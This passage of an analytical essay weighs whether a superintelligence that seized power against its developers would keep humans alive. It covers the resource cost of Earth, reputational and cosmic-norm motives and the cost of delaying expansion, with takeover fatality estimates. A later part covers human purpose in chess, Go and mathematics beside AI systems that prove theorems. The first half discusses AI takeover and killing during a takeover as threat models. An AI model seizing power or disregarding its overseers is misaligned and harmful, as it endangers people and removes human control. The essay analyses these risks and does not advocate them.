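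Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes a similar point about horses. Many are still alive because people enjoy having them around. To spare us for the same reason, an AI would have to enjoy having us around more than it would enjoy whatever it could build from our atoms.

These replies seem to give stronger reasons to doubt that humans would flourish than to doubt that they would survive. In most of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, people would live badly, but in many they would survive. The two also say that confining humanity to a "terrarium" would be a tragedy, because we could have filled the stars with life. That objection is about how much of the universe we get, so someone who only wants humans to live well somewhere need not share it. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they accept that survival is possible but think AI is overwhelmingly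 more likely to kill everyone.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), is much more hopeful. He thinks it about 85% likely that AIs that had seized power against their developers' intentions would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. A commenter who accepted much of his reasoning put the probability at 10 to 15% at most. The commenter argued that if developers could make an AI care about humans in the right way, it probably wouldn't have seized power. This is a good reason to be less optimistic about the AIs that take over than about AIs in general, although an AI could be too ambitious to obey us and still not want us dead.

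### Caution, reputation and cosmic norms

Even an AI with no kindness might keep us alive for its own purposes. *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter addressed to a future AI, argues that an AI about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and might later regret destroying Earth's living things. Bringing them back could take more resources than preserving them, and resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust it. But an AI could reduce the risk of regret by storing our genomes and brain scans, without keeping us alive.

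A reputation for restraint might also be useful. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. An AI that spared its makers would give any other superintelligence it met a sign that it could be trusted, and would give up little to do so. If an AI that killed us had a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a power that would punish it by taking a thousandth of its resources, its expected loss would be a billionth of those resources, about twice what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

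Another commenter replied that humans, like rocks, would be unable to negotiate with such minds, so destroying us would not count as betrayal. The calculation is also no more reliable than the guesses behind it, since some other power might prefer an AI that wasted nothing.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, develops a broader version of this idea. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. They might be alien civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running our world if it is a simulation. The host may have norms, as countries do, and a new superintelligence would have practical reasons to follow them if its interests depended on how the host reacted. It could also have moral reasons, just as a passenger in a sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open when everyone else wants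 it open, even if he is strong enough to impose his will.

The host might prefer newcomers whose goals are "resource-satiable", meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them. Bostrom thinks human goals are largely like this, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with such goals could leave Earth its sunlight and lose little by it. But Bostrom does not say that cosmic norms would protect a species as weak as ours, and they might just as well require us to make way. He also warns that it may be objectionable to care only about humans and other life on Earth.

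### Scarcity at the beginning

The price of $77 applies only if the AI already has the whole Sun. At first it would have only what it could get on Earth, where nearly everything useful to it is also useful to us. The Moon and the other rocky planets would come next. The Sun contains more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, but lifting all that matter out of the Sun's gravity would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in tens of millions of years. The nearest other star is over four light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than forty years to get there.

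Earth's price therefore starts very high and falls as the AI expands.

| What the AI can use | Earth's share | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Everything | $170 billion |
| The mass of the Moon and the rocky planets | About half | $85 billion |
| The mass of all the planets | 1 in 450 | $380 million |
| The mass of the Sun | 1 in 330,000 | $510,000 |
| The light of the Sun | 1 in 2.2 billion | $77 |
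| The light of the Milky Way | 1 in 2 × 10²⁰ | Less than a billionth of a dollar |

The price also depends on whether the AI wants light or matter. If it wanted raw material, Earth would cost it thousands of times more than Yudkowsky's figure even after it had learned to take the Sun apart. (Earth would then need another source of light, but a lamp as bright as our sunlight would use no more power than the gap in the shell would let through.)

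The small-share argument works only towards the bottom of the table. At the top, humans are in the position Shiller described, living on one planet that somebody else could use better. An AI that always gave us a billionth of whatever it had would eventually give us enough, but we would starve long before then.

Humans would also be at their most dangerous during this period. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) predicts that even minimally aligned AIs would let humanity survive if this is "trivially cheap and completely safe", but early on it might be neither. Greenblatt thinks a takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people, and that weaker AIs would be more likely to kill on a large scale because they would be less sure of winning. Levin, in *John Clark Levin’s Shortform* (2026), objects that humans would fight back rather than wait passively while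 industry destroyed their surroundings. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with less chance of anything in between.

### What a delay would cost

An AI that could wait would compare Earth with everything it might eventually reach. Sparing us would delay its expansion at the start but make very little difference after that. Suppose its industry doubled every month. Giving up half the available matter would put it one doubling, or one month, behind. If it set out from Earth with only a thousandth of the industry it could have built here, it would be about ten doublings, or ten months, behind. The doubling time is invented, but these delays are close to Greenblatt's estimate that keeping physical humans alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

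Several writers have estimated the value of that time. Ord's estimate is one part in five billion a year. Bostrom would accept a delay of ten million years to reduce risk by one percentage point, which implies a loss of less than 0.01 / 10⁷, or one part in a billion, a year. Pablo (2023), in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, suggests that we lose "maybe a billionth" of all attainable value in a decade.

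| Source of the figure | Loss from a year's delay | Loss from a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 60 billion |
| Bostrom | Less than 1 in 1 billion | Less than 1 in 12 billion |
| Pablo | About 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 120 billion |

At Ord's rate, a month's delay would cost Arnault less than $3. So a patient AI with the reachable universe ahead of it could spare Earth, even in the crowded early years, and give up a smaller share of its resources than an AI confined to the solar system would by leaving the gap.

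The absolute loss is still enormous. At Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁹ potential lives lost per second, a month's delay loses more than 10³⁵, so it matters what caring "a little" means. The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's 85% described an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. To that AI, eight billion humans are worth eight million stars, and the commenter thought it would slow its expansion to spare us. But if there are 10²² reachable stars and a year's delay loses one in five billion of them, it would wait only about two minutes. An AI willing to give up a fixed billionth of its resources for us would wait five years.

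Greenblatt means the second kind of concern, and he lists ways even that could fail. An impatient AI might lose more from a month's delay than it was willing to give up. Several AIs might be racing to expand their industry, and if each doubled its industry every month, one that waited a month would end up half the size of its rivals. An AI might also never get round to sparing us, since organizations are usually bad at carrying out very small priorities unrelated to their main work. Allowing for all this, and for the violence of the takeover itself, he estimates that if misaligned AIs took power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about half of the people now alive would die in expectation. He calls the subject very speculative and his notes "pretty low-effort".

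### Indifference and a love of excellence

The AI Yudkowsky describes doesn't care about humans, and it may not care about excellence either. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, he and Soares support one day building minds that surpass humanity, but they compare killing everyone in the way to what a supervillain would do. They also doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter. A perfectionist could admire its knowledge and engineering, but might find little else to value if it used them to cover the galaxy with something pointless. Humans would then have lost everything without making room for better lives or art.

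An indifferent AI would need a reason to spare us that served its other goals. We might be useful or dangerous to it, or a power it had to deal with might want us alive. It might also run out of uses for energy. Most of these reasons could disappear as it grew stronger or learned more. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page on the book's website, says that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

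An AI that valued excellence would have a better opinion of us, since humans prove theorems, write novels and sometimes act with great courage. But it could calculate what else our sunlight could support. If a computer powered by one star could run 10²⁵ human minds, Earth's share of the light could run about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, or more than half a million for each person now alive. An AI that wanted as much excellence as possible might appreciate everything humans had made and still take the light.

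A superintelligence would need more than a love of excellence to spare us. It might think living humans add a kind of value its own works cannot replace, accept a rule against killing, or reach a point where more sunlight no longer improved anything. It could also care about people themselves, and not only what they achieve.

Someone might persuade such an AI that human lives have a value it had overlooked, whereas an indifferent AI would have no reason to listen. But the first AI would also have a motive to collect all the sunlight, while an indifferent AI with modest goals might be satisfied with a few gigawatts and never build the shell.

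## Mathematics, chess and Go: human achievement beside better machines

Suppose a superintelligence leaves Earth its sunlight, and humans also get the galaxy that Bostrom wanted to reserve for them. They would have plenty of energy, food and space, but might still not live well. Many people want to do something that matters, or something that nobody else can do. Minds better at everything could take away that chance without using any energy that humans wanted.

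### Goods that more resources cannot multiply

A richer society can give its members better medicine, more free time and more of one another's company. It can also pay for teachers, libraries and chess clubs, which make understanding and skilled play easier to acquire. Nobody has less of these goods because a cleverer being has them too.

Other goods don't grow with wealth. Shulman and Bostrom describe the pleasure people take in relative status, or in power over others, as "structurally scarce". There is one world chess champion however many people play, and only one person or team can be first to prove a theorem. People are also needed only if things would go worse without them, so a machine that does their job better makes them less needed.

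How scarce these goods are depends partly on who is being compared. A country with a thousand chess clubs can have a thousand club champions. There are infinitely many theorems, so in principle everyone could be the first to prove one, but a machine might prove anything a human found interesting long before the human finished. Greater abundance could make this worse if most of the new resources went to machines that prove theorems. People are most likely to remain needed where someone wants them in particular, as when a child wants her father at the school play and not a more attentive stranger.

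### Chess and Go after the machines won

In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Programs are now much further ahead of human players in both games.

Strong programs clearly didn't stop people from playing chess. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, 25 years after Kasparov's defeat. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy both brought in new players, so the figure doesn't show that the programs made chess more popular.

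Professional Go players also made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program and 58 billion hypothetical game positions to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. Once these programs existed, professionals also played more moves that were new to the recorded games, and these moves became more closely associated with good play.

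Some of this improvement may be imitation. A player who memorizes a program's favourite openings will score well when a similar program evaluates the moves, and a move that is new to human games may be one that programs already play. But even a player who learned entirely from machines would play better Go than before. A superior mind that also teaches therefore benefits people who value skilled play.

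Go programs helped Lee Sedol's colleagues play better, but they did not benefit him. He cared about being the best player, and the programs had made that impossible. When he retired in 2019, he explained that even if he became the best human player, there would still be an opponent nobody could defeat.

According to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*, the British mathematician Richard Borcherds admits that AI is already better than him at almost everything he does. He expects mathematics to become like chess, which people still play, study and enjoy even though machines are better at it.

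Games are a limited guide to other kinds of work, though. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs because otherwise there would be no golf. Chess tournaments likewise forbid players to consult a computer, which harms nobody, because nobody needs the winning move for any other purpose. A hospital couldn't sensibly forbid its doctors to consult a better diagnostician, because when the result of some work matters to other people, doing it the hard way can harm them.

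### What mathematicians saw in 2026

People enjoy mathematics for its own sake, as they do a game, but they also want the answers, as they do in medicine. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematics has reached its "Move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, produced largely by a model it had not released. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, a single such system could have produced all 372 in about 47 days, not counting the problems it failed to solve. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in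 *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

Outside experts have checked only some of this. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable but worries about the proofs without Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

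Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to check that this statement is the real problem. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this for OpenAI's results. This matters in practice because there were discrepancies in an earlier OpenAI result, a solution published in September to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem.

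The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof the next day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

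Experts are beginning to accept AI proofs that they may not fully understand. In November, five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. They had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

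### What mathematicians think they have lost

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, found 16 problems from his area in the October release. He told French radio that he had cried, and that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested that the release had wiped out some early-career mathematicians' entire research programmes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Alpöge wrote that it was natural to feel "a loss of a principal guiding light", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. He also thought he was seeing the dawn of something far greater.

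Abundant resources would undo some of these losses. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Hannah Fry asks how anyone will justify funding a university department if AI can advance knowledge faster and more cheaply, and she worries that pure mathematics could become something people do only for "the recreational joy of it". In the same article, Nestor Guillen, a mathematics professor in New York, compares giving up problem solving to giving up dancing or poetry. In a very rich society, anyone who wanted to could spend a lifetime on number theory without justifying a salary, and Guillen's comparison would probably hold.

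In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that some young mathematician would write it up properly. Nobody had a reason to, because he had already claimed it. If mathematicians lose interest in a result once somebody else gets the credit for finding it first, machines could remove the incentive to work on a large part of mathematics, and no amount of funding would restore it.

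Some mathematicians think their profession has undervalued understanding. A professor writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* argues that over the past century mathematicians have given more prestige to proving results than to understanding them. Bessis begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London likewise says that her subject has always been about building structures and understanding them, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

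De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp and share, so that in principle anyone can check it without having to trust someone else. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng makes a similar point when she writes that flying a helicopter to the top of Everest would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering.

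If understanding is what matters, people still have plenty to do. Alpöge says he means to understand the argument and "to write it properly", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. But people have this explaining to do partly because machines explain badly. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that an expert who tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems said a journal editor would have put it "straight into the bin". A superintelligence would presumably write well. People could then understand far more mathematics than they do now, with the best teacher anyone has ever had, but nobody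 would need them to explain it to anyone else.

### If the value is in practical reason

Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006) suggests that a human proof of a theorem keeps much of its worth even if a machine has already proved the theorem. On the account that Shulman and Bostrom take from it, an achievement is valuable to the degree that it results from practical reason, the ability to choose goals and work out how to reach them. So winning at chess can be a real achievement even though checkmate is worth nothing in itself.

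If a mathematician spends ten years proving a theorem and then learns that a machine had proved it the week before she started, her reasoning is no less valuable, because she made the same plans and overcame the same difficulties as she would have without the machine. This would also be true if she had known about the machine's proof and chosen not to look at it, as people do with crossword answers. The machine's proof makes hers more like a game, because she could have avoided the difficulty, but on this account games can be excellent.

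She may still have lost something. In Hurka's points model, a goal counts for more when other goals serve it. A proof with seven goals, arranged as a main theorem, two intermediate results and four smaller ones, is worth 17 points. If the theorem would also have settled a question on which many other results depended, all seven goals would serve a larger one worth 8 points, for a total of 25. If a machine has already settled that question, she can no longer achieve the larger goal, and her proof is worth 17 points, about two-thirds of the total. The numbers are only illustrative, but on this model she can reasonably be disappointed without having wasted ten years.

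The same reasoning applies to work that people share with machines. Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis, building on a 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting, but he says Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. On this account, his achievement includes the parts he planned and carried out, but the steps he could not follow add little to it, even though they completed the proof.

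For a perfectionist who values the works themselves, a second proof matters only if it adds something, such as a clearer idea or a link to another subject. Many human proofs would do that now. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people could read, for example, would be a great advance on one that ran to 17 million lines of code. But once machines had found the clearest proofs as well, a human mathematician's work would add nothing to the world's stock of great mathematics, however well she had reasoned.

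### Purpose in a solved world

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do in a "solved world", in which technology has matured and machines can do everything more efficiently than we can. Losing paid work is the easier part, since children and retired people don't have jobs and we don't think their lives are failures. The harder part is that machines would remove the practical reasons for much of what we do in our free time. There would be little point in going to the gym if a pill kept you just as fit, or in shopping for a present if a machine could choose one your friend would like more.

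Bostrom thinks a good deal would be left. People could have far more pleasure and richer experiences of beauty and truth. They could do things for their own sake, remain tied to traditions that require human participation, and take on artificial purposes, as players do when they try to win a game.

By this standard, the mathematician still has the pleasure of working out her proof and the experience of finally seeing why the theorem is true. But her work no longer has a natural purpose, since nobody needs the proof. She can give it an artificial one by deciding to prove the theorem unaided. That purpose may seem flimsy, because she could drop it whenever the work became unpleasant. Bostrom answers that other people can give us purposes too. If her friends or her old teacher want *her* to find a proof herself, a machine cannot do it for her. The purpose is still somewhat artificial if they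 want it only to give her something to do. But many ordinary purposes depend on other people's wishes in this way, and few of us think less of a home-cooked birthday dinner because a restaurant could have made a better one.

On both Bostrom's account and the practical-reason account, a human proof keeps much of its worth, but for different reasons. Somebody proving theorems alone on a distant planet could have all the value of practical reason but very little of the value of being wanted. Bostrom's approach also makes humans depend more on one another and less on machines, which may be fortunate if the machines take no interest in us.

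Neither account gives Lee Sedol what he wanted, which was to be first. Perhaps people could learn not to want that, or alter their own minds so that coming second to a machine no longer hurt. People who grew up alongside superior minds might not need to, since hardly anyone today feels humiliated that a crane can lift more than they can. But a person who stops wanting to be first still has not got what she wanted, and someone who believes that being first is good in itself will count this as a loss.

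### Leaving some problems to humans

Superior minds could give humans a chance to be first by leaving them some problems. More modestly, AI companies could avoid questions that people are already working on. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who complains that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has matured. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. A rule against such efforts would protect open discussion as well as the chance to be first.

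Reserving problems permanently would sacrifice more than reserving stars, because a theorem, unlike most stars, often has no substitute. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If machines left it alone, those proofs would still rest on an unproved assumption, and superhuman mathematics might be much poorer without them. Less would be lost by reserving problems whose solutions wouldn't lead to other results, but people would probably care less about solving them. Reserving a problem in medicine would be hard to justify if patients were dying in the meantime.

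Machines could limit the loss by leaving a set of problems to humans for only a century. Suppose, very pessimistically, that this delayed everything else they did by a century. Ord estimates a loss of one part in five billion for each year of delay, so they would lose about one part in fifty million of what they could achieve. A perfectionist who gives excellence strict priority would refuse even that loss, but most others could accept it easily. Humans would have the chance to be first, though they might not solve the problems in that time.

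Machines could also solve the problems and withhold the answers from humans. Superhuman mathematics would lose almost nothing, because the machines could still use the theorems. But the human who eventually found a proof would not be the first to find one, and if she took pride in believing she was, it would be because the machines had misled her. It would be more honest to agree openly that the machines will withhold their answers. Everyone would know that the answers existed, as everyone at a chess tournament knows that a phone could find better moves. She would still be the first human to prove the theorem, just as the world champion is the best human at chess.
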